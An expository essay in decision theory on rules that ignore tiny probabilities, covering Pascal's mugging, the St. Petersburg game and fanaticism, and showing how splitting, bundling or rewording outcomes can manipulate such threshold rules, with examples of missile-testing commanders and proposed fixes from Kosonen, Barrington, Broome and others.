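# Exploiting rules that ignore tiny probabilities by splitting, bundling and rewording outcomes

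## Why ignore tiny probabilities, and what a threshold rule must divide up

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, probability discounting is the view that an agent should treat every probability below some small threshold as zero before comparing its options. Philosophers also call it Nicolausian discounting, after the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. The rule appeals because it stops an agent from giving up something valuable for a tiny chance of a vast reward. However, it applies to the probabilities of outcomes, and the same possible harm or benefit can fall above or below the threshold depending on how finely one describes it. Someone who controls the description can therefore change what the rule recommends without changing anything else.

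### Expected utility and vast rewards

In the standard theory a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option X is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here o stands for each possible outcome, p(o) for its probability if the agent takes X, and u(o) for its utility. Suppose one happy day is worth one unit of utility, and an agent must choose between two happy days for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of twelve happy days and otherwise none. The sure option scores 2 and the gamble scores 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 0 = 3, so under the theory the agent should choose the gamble.

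Few people would object to that until the prize is enormous and its probability tiny. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting ten times his money back at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal answers that repayment of such a sum is much less likely still, so the bigger promise doesn't help the mugger. The mugger then claims magical powers with which he can grant any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion) to his having the powers and keeping his word. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Since the expected value of the offer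 is 100 happy days, Pascal hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, in which, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

Pascal might have repeated his earlier answer and let his belief in the promise shrink faster than the promise grew. Kosonen's doctoral thesis on such cases, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), notes that Baumann defends this reply. Robin Hanson has supported it by arguing that when very many people exist, they cannot all control one another's existence, so the probability that someone controls a great many of them should be reduced in proportion to their number. Kosonen answers that this penalty is less convincing when the mugger offers to prolong Pascal's own life, since it is not so surprising that a person has a special position with regard to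 his own future. The reply also has to hold for every promise the mugger could make, because if Pascal's probability levels off anywhere above zero, the mugger can overcome it by raising the prize.

The older case is a game of chance. In a letter of 9 September 1713, which appears in translation in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Nicolaus Bernoulli asked what a player should expect to win if he throws a die until a six comes up and the prize doubles with every throw: 1 coin, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Gabriel Cramer simplified the game in 1728, and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published it ten years later. In the usual modern version someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible length of the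 game adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. An agent who maximises expected money would pay any finite price for a single game, although half of all games pay two dollars and only one in 1,024 pays more than $1,024. Nicolaus Bernoulli thought that no sensible person would give even twenty coins to play. Daniel proposed that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many, which makes the game's expected utility finite. But this explanation depends on the prizes being money. As Kosonen points out, the prizes could instead be something like days of life, which may not lose value in the same way, in which case the infinite sum returns.

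What the two cases share is a utility scale without a ceiling, and a short proof shows why that is enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, start from any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero. If utility has no upper limit, there is some finite payoff y worth more than 1/p times as much as x. Multiply the value of y by p and the result is still greater than the value of x, so a chance p of y beats x for certain. Nothing in the proof depends on how good x is or how small p is. Most of the literature calls this conclusion fanaticism: any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a good that is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas prefer the word recklessness. (Putting a ceiling on utility would block the proof, though a high enough ceiling would still leave Pascal without his wallet.)

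They also show how an agent could get there by steps that each look reasonable. A person on his deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the person's ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

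One familiar defence of expected utility is that it does best in the long run, because over many gambles the average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value. Kosonen observes that this depends on which gambles the agent will face. Someone who accepted the mugger's offer every second for eighty years, with an independent 1-in-10-quadrillion chance each time, would have about one chance in four million of ever collecting, so refusing every time would almost certainly turn out better. The other common defence derives expected utility from axioms of rational preference. It is harder to dismiss, because anyone who rejects the theory must say which axiom to give up.

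### The threshold rule

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution to the game was that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (in the translation Kosonen quotes), even though they can carry a very large expectation. The simplest modern form of the rule is naive discounting. An agent picks a threshold t, drops every outcome whose own probability is below t, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then maximises expected utility.

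Two philosophers have revived the idea but disagree about whether it is binding. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but need not. Part of his case, as Kosonen reports it, concerns the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which gains and losses alternate so that their sum depends on the order in which they are added. Expected utility theory therefore assigns the game no definite value, but an agent who ignores the long sequences of flips gets a reasonable one. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, makes the rule a requirement. He argues that in cases like the mugging and the St. Petersburg game, people who don't follow it will needlessly and with high probability end up "poor and on death's door". So Smith's view allows Pascal either to pay the mugger or to refuse, while Monton's implies that paying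 is a mistake.

Monton reduces the small probability to zero, and the mugging shows why a milder reduction would fail. Suppose Pascal treats his 1 in 10 quadrillion as if it were a thousand times smaller. The offer is now worth a tenth of a day, and he keeps his wallet. The mugger then multiplies the promise by a thousand, and the offer is worth 100 days again. Because the prize has no upper limit, the mugger can offset a reduction by any fixed factor, but no prize can make up for multiplication by zero. Monton's rule therefore applies "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". A partial reduction can still be useful above the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Monton's suggestion of a smooth discount function, under which probabilities just above the threshold count for almost nothing, so that an agent's choices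 do not change abruptly at a single point.

The word "discounting" can mislead here. Economists who discount the future usually give later benefits less weight without ignoring them. In behavioural psychology, "probability discounting" is the tendency of people and animals to value a reward less as it becomes less certain. Mintz-Woo (2017), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, uses the same phrase for multiplying an outcome's value by its probability, which expected utility theory already does.

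Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities vary widely. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which lies between the chance of fifty tails in a row with a fair coin and the chance of fifty-one. According to Kosonen, he regards the threshold as subjective within reason and does not think one figure is correct for everybody.

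These figures lead to quite different advice. With naive discounting, the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13 on Buffon's threshold, $17 on Condorcet's and $50 on Monton's, because each term that isn't ignored adds one dollar. A 500-mile drive carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, a figure that *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill. A driver who judged that trip by itself and used Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold would see no reason to fasten a seat belt. Monton's threshold avoids this, but $50 still looks like a lot to pay for the game.

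A lower threshold also brings back more of the original problem. With Monton's figure, the person on the deathbed keeps trading with the devil for about 35,200 rounds and stops with roughly one chance in 2 quadrillion of living beyond the night. It is hard to see why those trades are acceptable if the remaining ones are not. Kosonen, drawing on Beckstead and Thomas, concludes that no threshold seems to rule out all the objectionable choices and only those, though she adds that a vague threshold softens the problem somewhat. Her conclusion seems right, but it is an objection to where the line falls and would not persuade a determined defender of the rule. People do appear to neglect events of small probability, as Bernoulli supposed. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, found support for this conjecture in an experiment that varied the maximum length of the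 game, though the result does not settle whether people are right to neglect such events.

### Prospects, outcomes and states

An agent needs a list of possibilities before she can apply a threshold. Decision theorists describe an option as a prospect, meaning its possible outcomes together with their probabilities. A state is a way the world might be, and the state and the chosen option together determine the outcome, which is what the decision-maker ends up with. Pascal, for example, thinks there is 1 chance in a quadrillion that the mugger has magical powers, and 1 in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will also keep his promise. That leaves 9 in 10 quadrillion that he has them but will break his promise. The table measures outcomes in happy days gained or lost relative to a baseline, which is Pascal walking away with his wallet. The last row adds an option that the mugger never offers,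 the same promise for nothing.

| Option | Has powers, keeps promise (1 in 10 quadrillion) | Has powers, breaks promise (9 in 10 quadrillion) | Has no powers (all the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay with the wallet | 1,000 quadrillion, less 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Take the same promise for free | 1,000 quadrillion | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a state, and each row is a prospect. The three states form a partition, a division of the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. The partition would be coarser if the first two columns were joined into a single cell, "has powers", and finer if the last column were divided according to whether it rains tomorrow. Different states can have the same outcome. If Pascal pays, he loses one day in two of the states, so the probability of that outcome is the sum of the two states' probabilities.

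Almost everyone accepts statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. In the table, the free promise is better than refusing in the first column and equal to it in the other two, so it dominates. But if an agent sets the probability of the first column to zero, both options amount to nothing for certain, and the rule ranks them as equal. Bringing the neglected possibilities back as tie-breakers gives the right answer here, but Kosonen finds that rules with this repair still violate dominance in more complicated cases.

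Monton's threshold removes the first column of the table, since 1 in 10 quadrillion is less than 1 in 2 quadrillion, and Pascal keeps his wallet. But his probability that the mugger has magical powers at all is 1 in a quadrillion, which is above the threshold. If Pascal considers that possibility instead, he may not ignore it. It would bring him 100 quadrillion days on average, because a magician keeps his promise one time in ten, so the expected gain is again 100 days and he pays. A defender of the rule can object that "has powers" is too coarse to count as a state, since it does not settle what Pascal receives. This is fair, but an agent who demands ever finer descriptions may end up with nothing above the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that one drawback of excluding improbable states is that an agent's choices come to depend on how one describes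 the world. Buffon, Condorcet and Monton each proposed a threshold, but an agent cannot use one without also settling which descriptions of the possibilities it applies to.

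## Splitting and bundling the outcomes of a single choice

Naive discounting drops every outcome whose probability is below t and rescales the rest. Kosonen defines it by conditional probability: the agent evaluates each option on the supposition that one of its outcomes with a probability of at least t will occur. The score of an option X is therefore

score(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o) ÷ Σ p(o)

where both sums run only over the outcomes that she keeps. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *an epistemic defense of rounding down*, describes much the same procedure as "truncated" maximisation of expected value. Suppose t is 0.001 and an option offers a 0.6 chance of 10 units of utility, a 0.0005 chance of a million units, and otherwise nothing. Its expected utility is 506. After the agent deletes the million, the option scores 6 ÷ 0.9995, or just over 6.

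The choice now depends on what counts as one outcome, and another person can influence that in several ways. An adviser to a factory owner who is worried about fire can redescribe the same facts by listing a fire before noon and a fire after noon as two outcomes. He can add a trivial real difference, for instance by arranging the stock so that a fire would destroy one of two nearly identical warehouses. Or he can make a new claim, such as that the factory next door stores fireworks. Redescription gives the owner no information, so her choice should not change. A trivial real difference alters the stakes slightly, so it could reasonably change only a close decision. A new claim may give her good reason to change her mind, and the rule is at fault only if her choice changes much more than the evidence warrants.

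### Splitting a danger until it disappears

Suppose an option has a 0.4 chance of a harm worth −1,000 and a 0.6 chance of a benefit worth 10, so its expected utility is −394. An agent deletes any outcome with a probability below 0.001. If the harm is divided into 400 equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of exactly 0.001 and she keeps them all, but if it is divided into 401, each has a probability of about 0.000998 and she deletes them all. Only the benefit is then left, so its probability becomes one and the option scores 10. More generally, a harm of probability p disappears when it is divided equally into more than p/t outcomes, where t is the threshold. Splitting the harm makes no difference in expected utility theory, because the probabilities of the pieces add up to the same total however many there are.

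A lower threshold requires more pieces, but they aren't much harder to produce. On Monton's figure of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the same harm must be split into more than 800 trillion pieces. Nobody could write out that many, but fifty coin flips have more than 1,100 trillion possible sequences. If someone flips a coin fifty times after the harm occurs, and the agent counts each sequence as a separate outcome, she will ignore a harm that has a 40 per cent chance of happening.

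A defender of the rule can easily answer that the coin flips make no difference to anyone, so the agent should count all the sequences as one outcome. That seems right for mere redescription, but it does not cover a case that Barrington describes. Boris and Doris are military commanders on opposite sides of a war, and each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Their countries have developed identical missiles, which both commanders would like to test. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's malfunctions, it will hit a nearby building with 100 people inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit either a nearby building with 99 people inside or one with 101, with equal probability. A successful test is worth 10, not firing is worth 0, and Barrington represents the absolute duty by giving any killing a value of minus infinity. The threshold for ignoring a probability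 is 0.003.

| Commander | Missile works | Missile malfunctions | Expected deaths | Outcomes above the threshold | Score for firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 0.996 | 100 die (0.004) | 0.4 | Works; 100 die | −∞ |
| Doris | 0.996 | 99 die (0.002) or 101 die (0.002) | 0.4 | Works | 10 |

Boris must not fire, but Doris fires because she ignores both ways of killing civilians. The example also works with finite values. If each death counted as −100, firing would score about −30 for Boris and still 10 for Doris.

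Barrington points out that Boris and Doris are in different situations, which each has described correctly, so this is not strictly a case of one world under two descriptions. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because nobody can solve it by declaring one description to be the right one. Dividing outcomes only where the agent prefers one to another would not help either, provided Doris would rather kill 99 people than 101. A real but trivial difference between the two commanders' situations reverses the decision. Even a large danger can be ignored in this way. If Doris's missile had a 90 per cent chance of malfunctioning and was then equally likely to hit any of 301 buildings, each with a different number of occupants, she would still ignore the chance of hitting each one.

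A natural fix is to let the threshold depend on the number of outcomes. Doris has two fatal outcomes where Boris has one, so perhaps her threshold should be half of his, in which case neither may fire. Barrington responds with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is slightly safer. Suppose its chance of malfunctioning is 0.0029, just below the threshold, so Morris may fire. Someone then offers him one of 400 equally likely prizes of different values if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome now has a probability of about 0.0025, so every possible outcome falls below the old threshold, and Morris lowers it until the prizes count. But a malfunction is more likely than any single prize, so it now counts too, and the rule forbids a test that it allowed before the prize was offered.

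A threshold set relative to each possibility's most likely alternative has a related weakness. Barrington attributes such a rule to Lee-Stronach (2018). Suppose that a missile works with probability 0.998 and malfunctions with probability 0.002, and that the relative threshold comes to about 0.003 in absolute terms. If someone divides success into two equally likely outcomes, the most likely alternative becomes half as probable. The threshold then falls to about 0.0015, and the commander can no longer ignore the malfunction. Someone could divide success ever more finely to force the commander to consider any risk, however small, and so prevent almost any action. Splitting the harm under an ordinary threshold would instead make almost any action acceptable.

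Another suggestion, which Kosonen attributes to Nicholas Smith, is that the threshold might not apply to prospects with a finite number of possible outcomes. Boris and Doris would then both decide by expected utility, and neither would fire. But Pascal's mugging also has a finite number of outcomes, so an agent using this exemption would hand over the wallet.

Improving an option can lower its score, even when the change can only benefit the agent. In an example of Kosonen's, the threshold is 0.03 and money is worth its face value. Option A pays $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing. Option B is the same except that in one state, with probability 0.01, it pays $100 where A pays $10. So B pays $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. The agent deletes the $100 outcome from both options, since neither 0.01 nor 0.02 reaches the threshold.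 She then divides what is left by the remaining probability, 0.99 for A and 0.98 for B, which gives A a score of about $5.05 and B a score of $5.00. She prefers A, although B is never worse and sometimes pays $90 more, because the upgrade moved probability from an outcome she counts to one she ignores. Kosonen presents the example against a version of the rule that brings back unlikely outcomes to break ties. That version also prefers A, since the two scores are not tied.

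### When every outcome falls below the threshold

Kosonen calls a more extreme difficulty the Outcome Individuation Problem. With enough detail, every outcome has a negligible probability, and it is unclear whether any way of telling outcomes apart is privileged. If the agent deletes every outcome, the remaining probability is zero, and she can't rescale by dividing by it. Ordinary, attractive gambles can cause this. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If t is 0.001 and N is 999, each of the 1,001 equally likely payments has a probability below the threshold, yet the game pays $499 on average and the player can lose at most one dollar.

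Kosonen considers letting the agent lower her threshold until at least some outcomes reach it. That works for Pruss's game, because all the payments reach it together. It would work less well if the number generator were very slightly biased towards −1. The loss of a dollar would then reach the threshold first, and an agent who stopped there would treat that loss as certain and refuse to play. She could lower the threshold further, but she would need a rule for where to stop, and the Morris case shows that a lower threshold can also make her consider a danger she had good reason to ignore.

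Lowering the threshold does not help when payoffs vary continuously. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a prospect that gives between zero and one year of happy life, with the exact length chosen at random from all the real numbers in that range. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so any threshold above zero would exclude them all. Expected utility theory handles this by replacing the sum with an integral over the range of payoffs, which gives an average of half a year. Kosonen has a similar example in which a dart with an infinitely fine tip lands on a board where every point has a different utility. She notes that a defender might dismiss such cases as rare, since in practice some outcomes almost always have a probability above zero. This is a reasonable reply to the dart example, but Pruss's game needs only a finite list of outcomes.

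Beckstead and Thomas also show that the same problem arises with ordinary descriptions of outcomes. Suppose the devil offers a person ten years of happy life with probability one half. If "ten years of happy life" is a single outcome, its probability is far above any plausible threshold, and the person should accept. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If each way is a separate outcome, the person ignores them all and considers only the chance of getting nothing, so the offer appears worthless. This result doesn't require anyone to invent trivial differences between outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas call the common formulation of the rule "fatally flawed" for these reasons, and they would rather discount unusually good and bad outcomes than individually unlikely ones.

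### Bundling a promise until it counts

Grouping outcomes more coarsely would restore the devil's ten years, but it also helps the mugger, as it did when Pascal considered only whether the man had magical powers. Suppose that an agent with a threshold of 0.001 meets a stranger who wants her wallet. She considers only whether the stranger will reward her in some way, which has probability 0.001, or won't, which has probability 0.999. Both probabilities reach the threshold, so she ignores neither outcome. She must then decide how much the reward is worth. Nearly all of the 0.001 comes from modest repayments worth a unit or two of utility, but she also thinks there is 1 chance in 10¹⁵ that the stranger will use magic to give her 10²⁴ units.

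If he rewards her at all, the chance that he does so by magic is 10⁻¹⁵ ÷ 10⁻³, or one in a trillion. The average value of a reward is therefore about 10¹² units, and multiplying that by 0.001 gives 10⁹, so she hands over the wallet. The vast reward contributes exactly what it would under expected utility theory, because she applied the threshold to the whole cell rather than to the magic alone. Now suppose she lists magic and modest repayment separately. The probability of magic is far below the threshold, and without it the probability of modest repayment is below 0.001 by one part in a trillion. She deletes both outcomes and keeps her wallet. The offer is worth a billion units on the first list and nothing on the second, although the facts and her probabilities are the same.

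This bundle only redescribes outcomes, and the defender can object, as with "has powers", that the cell is too coarse to count as an outcome. But "ten years of happy life" also leaves a lot open. The defender needs to say which details an outcome may leave open, in a way that rules out the mugger's description but not everyday ones.

New claims make bundling even easier. Suppose the agent at first gives modest repayment a probability of only 0.0002. The cell "rewards me somehow" is then below the threshold, and the offer is worth nothing to her. The stranger then mentions that he has a well-paid job, and she believes him enough to raise that probability to 0.001. This is relevant evidence, but at one or two units per repayment, it should raise the offer's value by less than two thousandths of a unit. Instead, the value rises from zero to about a billion units, although a well-paid job has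 no bearing on whether he can do magic.

When the agent bundles outcomes, the mugger only needs her to give something ordinary a probability of one in a thousand and the extraordinary claim any probability above zero, so he no longer has to persuade her of anything extraordinary.

### Merging outcomes before discounting

A rule that ignores improbable outcomes needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices as bad as those of expected utility theory or to circular preferences, where an agent prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

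*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the Effective Altruism Forum essay, contains one of the more detailed attempts, in which the agent merges neighbouring payoffs before applying the threshold. She divides the range of payoffs into intervals that are each just probable enough to count, replaces the payoffs in each interval with their average, and then calculates expected utility as usual. In Beckstead and Thomas's example with a threshold of 0.001, she would divide the year into a thousand equal intervals, each with a probability of 0.001, keep them all, and correctly value the prospect at half a year. The result depends heavily on how much she merges. As the author observes, an agent who merges all the outcomes into one before discounting will never ignore anything, because the probability of getting some outcome is always one, so she will simply maximise expected utility.

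The author also finds a case in which merging as little as possible gives a bad result. The threshold is one in a million, and an agent can exchange one unit of utility for either of two gambles. Gamble A has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of winning ten million units and an equal chance of winning one unit. Gamble B has the same chance of winning ten million units and an equal chance of winning nine million. Each prize's probability is below the threshold, but merging the two prizes in each gamble gives a combined probability of about 1.3 in a million, which is enough to count. A is then worth about 6.7 units and B about 12.7, so the agent would give up the sure unit for either. The author accepts this for B, where two unlikely prizes of similar size together make a large prize likely enough to matter. In A, the small prize only lifts the large one over the threshold. A mugger could bring the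 fanaticism back in the same way, by adding a real but worthless prize to his promise.

To prevent this, the author adds a tolerance. The agent may merge two payoffs only if they are close enough, for instance within a factor of ten of each other. The two prizes in gamble A then remain separate and she ignores both, while those in gamble B still merge. This improves the rule, because a vast prize can now pass the threshold only if the agent has at least a t chance of getting a prize at least a tenth as large. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least a tenth of an enormous prize isn't the victim of a mugging. The tolerance also handles Doris's case, since 99 deaths and 101 deaths are close enough to merge. Their combined probability is 0.004, as in Boris's case, so she may not fire.

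But the tolerance still allows splitting when the outcomes are spaced more widely. Suppose Doris's two buildings contain 10 and 190 people. The missile still has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning, and the expected number of deaths is still 0.4. Since 190 is nineteen times 10, the two outcomes don't merge, each keeps its probability of 0.002, and Doris fires. The author considers a far more extreme prospect, with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times larger than the one before. The agent would delete them all. The author admits to having no solution, but adds that no decision theory gives a sensible verdict on such a prospect. That may be true of the two million payoffs, but the same problem arises with two buildings, and expected utility theory handles that case without difficulty.

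The verdict can also depend on who chooses the neighbourhoods. Suppose a missile test works with probability 0.994 and is then worth 3 units. Otherwise the missile hits one of three buildings, with 5, 40 and 300 people inside, each with probability 0.002. Each death counts as −10 and the threshold is again 0.003. The tolerance allows the agent to merge the 5-death outcome with the 40-death outcome, or the 40 with the 300, but not the 5 with the 300.

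| What the agent merges | What she ignores | Score for firing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths with 40 deaths | 300 deaths | 2.1 |
| 40 deaths with 300 deaths | 5 deaths | −3.8 |

Not firing scores zero, so an adviser who wants the test to go ahead will recommend the grouping in the top row, and one who opposes it will recommend the other grouping. Both follow the proposal correctly. Readers of the essay asked whether a person should similarly group the risks of separate decisions, such as driving and cycling, and its author conceded that the issue is "tricky".

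The agent could fix the order of merging in advance, so that her advisers can't get a different answer by regrouping the same facts. A cautious agent might always start by merging the worst outcome with its nearest neighbour, which in this example gives firing a score of −3.8, so she refuses the test. But advisers can still change the facts slightly. Suppose someone who wants the test to proceed evacuates eleven people from the middle building, leaving 29. Because 300 is more than ten times 29, the worst outcome no longer has a neighbour within the tolerance. The agent therefore ignores it, merges 29 with 5, and gives firing a score of about 2.3. The evacuation improves the expected utility of firing only slightly, to about −3.7, but the agent now accepts the test because she ignores the building with 300 people in it.

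## Attempts to fix one correct division of outcomes or states

If an agent's verdict on a missile test depends on which buildings her adviser groups together, she needs a way to decide which grouping is correct. She could use her own preferences. Under a principle that Kosonen calls Individuation by Preference, two possibilities count as different outcomes if and only if the agent prefers one to the other, so all possibilities with the same utility count as one outcome. Suppose she is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, and a gamble offers a 0.0006 chance of each. For her these are one outcome with a probability of 0.0012, which is above a threshold of 0.001, so she doesn't ignore it.

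### Grouping outcomes by preference

Individuating outcomes by preference prevents exploitation by mere redescription. If a factory owner minds a fire equally at any hour, an adviser can't divide it into fires before and after noon, or by the results of irrelevant coin flips. The principle also rules out the coarse description that helped the mugger, "rewards me somehow". The agent would much rather have 10²⁴ units of utility than a modest repayment, so that description covers at least two outcomes, and the probability of the ordinary one no longer counts towards the threshold for the magical one.

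The adviser's cheapest reply is to make the pieces differ in a way that the agent cares about. Suppose the option is the earlier one, with a 0.4 chance of a harm worth −1,000 and a 0.6 chance of a benefit worth 10, the threshold is still 0.001, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility. The adviser divides the harm into 401 equally likely cases and promises compensation of nothing in the first, one cent in the second, two cents in the third, and so on up to $4. Because the agent prefers more money to less, she now has 401 different outcomes, each with a probability just below the threshold, and she ignores them all. The compensation averages $2 across these cases, which have a total probability of 0.4, so the adviser pays eighty cents on average. This raises the option's expected utility from −394 to −393.2, but its score from −394 to 10.

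If the cases have to differ by whole cents, a very low threshold makes the trick expensive. With Monton's threshold, the compensation would be as much as $8 trillion. But the adviser could instead flip a coin fifty times after the harm and hand over a different trinket for each heads. If the trinkets are worth slightly irregular amounts between one and two cents, every sequence of flips can have a different total value, and all fifty trinkets together cost him at most a dollar.

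A defender could fairly object that nobody has preferences that precise. But if the agent is indifferent between amounts that are close together, her preferences no longer divide the possibilities into separate cells. If she doesn't care about a single cent, she is indifferent between each case in the row and the next, yet she prefers the last case to the first because it comes with $4. The principle would then require her to put every pair of neighbours in the same cell and the two ends in different cells, which is impossible. She would have to choose where to draw the lines between cells, and the result would depend on her choice, as it did when she merged payoffs within a tolerance.

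John Broome proposed a stricter principle in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. It treats possibilities as different outcomes if some difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other, and as the same outcome otherwise. Broome was not writing about thresholds. He wanted to know when a person may avoid a charge of inconsistency by describing the options more finely (Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, since it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay in. These preferences go in a circle unless "staying at home" is really two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. However, anyone can remove any such circle by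 splitting outcomes, so every set of preferences can satisfy the requirement of consistency, and the requirement rules nothing out. Mamou (2018) calls this the "emptiness problem" in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Broome's principle limits the new distinctions to those that someone could have a good reason to care about.

If a threshold rule uses Broome's principle to individuate outcomes, an agent's whims do not split one outcome into many. Suppose the factory owner is superstitious about numbers, and her adviser attaches a different lucky number to each of the 401 cases. If she prefers some numbers to others, individuation by preference turns the cases into 401 outcomes. Under Broome's principle, the cases remain one outcome as long as a lucky number gives nobody a reason to prefer one fire to another.

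The cents are harder to dismiss, because preferring more money to less is clearly rational. A defender might reply that rationality requires indifference to a cent when so much else is at stake. That may be right for one cent, but it is much less plausible for the $4 between the first case and the last, and the defender again has to say where along the row the difference begins to matter. Broome's principle fails more clearly in the case of the two military commanders. Preferring 99 deaths to 101 is surely rational, so Doris still has two fatal outcomes under the principle, and she still fires.

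There is also a dispute about which reasons justify dividing an outcome. Filipović varies the example, following the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly for having refused to visit real ones. It isn't clear whether feeling silly justifies treating "staying at home" as two outcomes. That depends on whether the feeling changes the value of staying at home, and Filipović argues that we can't know this without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally draw the distinction. An adviser who wants to hide a danger could therefore divide it by features whose importance is disputable, and the agent would have to settle each dispute before applying her threshold.

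The philosopher James Dreier proposed a more permissive test. It lets Maurice draw his distinction if he has a further preference that supports it, even one about a choice he could never face. Mamou objects that the test would reject some people whose preferences seem reasonable and accept others for the wrong reason. The test would also still allow distinctions based on the adviser's cents, since the agent cares about money and would choose the larger amount in any direct comparison.

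Broome also considered leaving the outcomes separate and requiring the agent to be indifferent between them. Filipović reports that Broome regarded this as essentially the same condition as his principle, while Mamou treats the two as distinct remedies. The choice between them makes little difference in expected utility theory, but it can change the result under a threshold rule. If the 401 uncompensated harms are one outcome, the agent counts a 0.4 chance of disaster, but if they are 401 outcomes that she must be indifferent between, she ignores every one of them. A threshold rule therefore needs a principle that merges outcomes, not just one that requires indifference between them.

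Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes an agent's description of her problem captures everything relevant to her, and does not address whether the description is legitimate. He quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's requirement that a description of the states "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed". An agent who maximises expected utility can safely follow this requirement, because adding detail never changes an option's expected utility. But if an agent ignores states whose probability is below a threshold, each further detail she cares about divides the states into less probable ones. More of them then fall below the threshold, so describing her situation more carefully may lead her to ignore more of it.

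### Moving the threshold

If no principle fixes the cells, an agent might adjust the threshold to fit them. Lowering it until at least one outcome counts gives her something to consider, but it doesn't help with the compensated harm. The benefit has a probability of 0.6 and already counts, so she has no reason to lower the threshold, and she still ignores the 401 harmful outcomes.

If the threshold fell as the number of outcomes rose, the agent would have to consider those harms again. It would also have to consider possibilities that it had good reason to ignore. Barrington showed this with the example of the commander Morris, whose safe missile test became forbidden when someone added a prize for success.

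A mugger can use the same weakness to make Pascal take his promise into account again. Suppose Pascal sets his threshold at 0.002 divided by the number of possible outcomes, so that it is 0.001 when there are two. The probability that the mugger's magic is real is 1 in 10 quadrillion, far below the threshold, so Pascal ignores it. The mugger then adds that if the promise fails, he will flip a coin 45 times and give Pascal an almost worthless trinket for each heads, each with a slightly different value. This creates about 35 trillion new outcomes and lowers the threshold to about 1 in 18 quadrillion. The probability of magic is now above the threshold, so the offer is worth 100 happy days again and Pascal hands over the wallet, even though nothing the mugger added makes his magic more believable.

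Barrington considers a defender who asks to see all the probabilities in a decision before choosing the threshold. For example, a clinician has an absolute duty not to kill her patients, but ignores any risk below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. A second dose, which she has turned pink by mixing in a chemical, has a 1 in a million chance. She ignores both risks and is therefore indifferent between the doses, although the pink one is a hundred times deadlier. The defender fixes this by moving the threshold to 1 in 50 million, between the two risks. The ordinary dose is then best, giving no vaccine is second, and the pink dose is worst.

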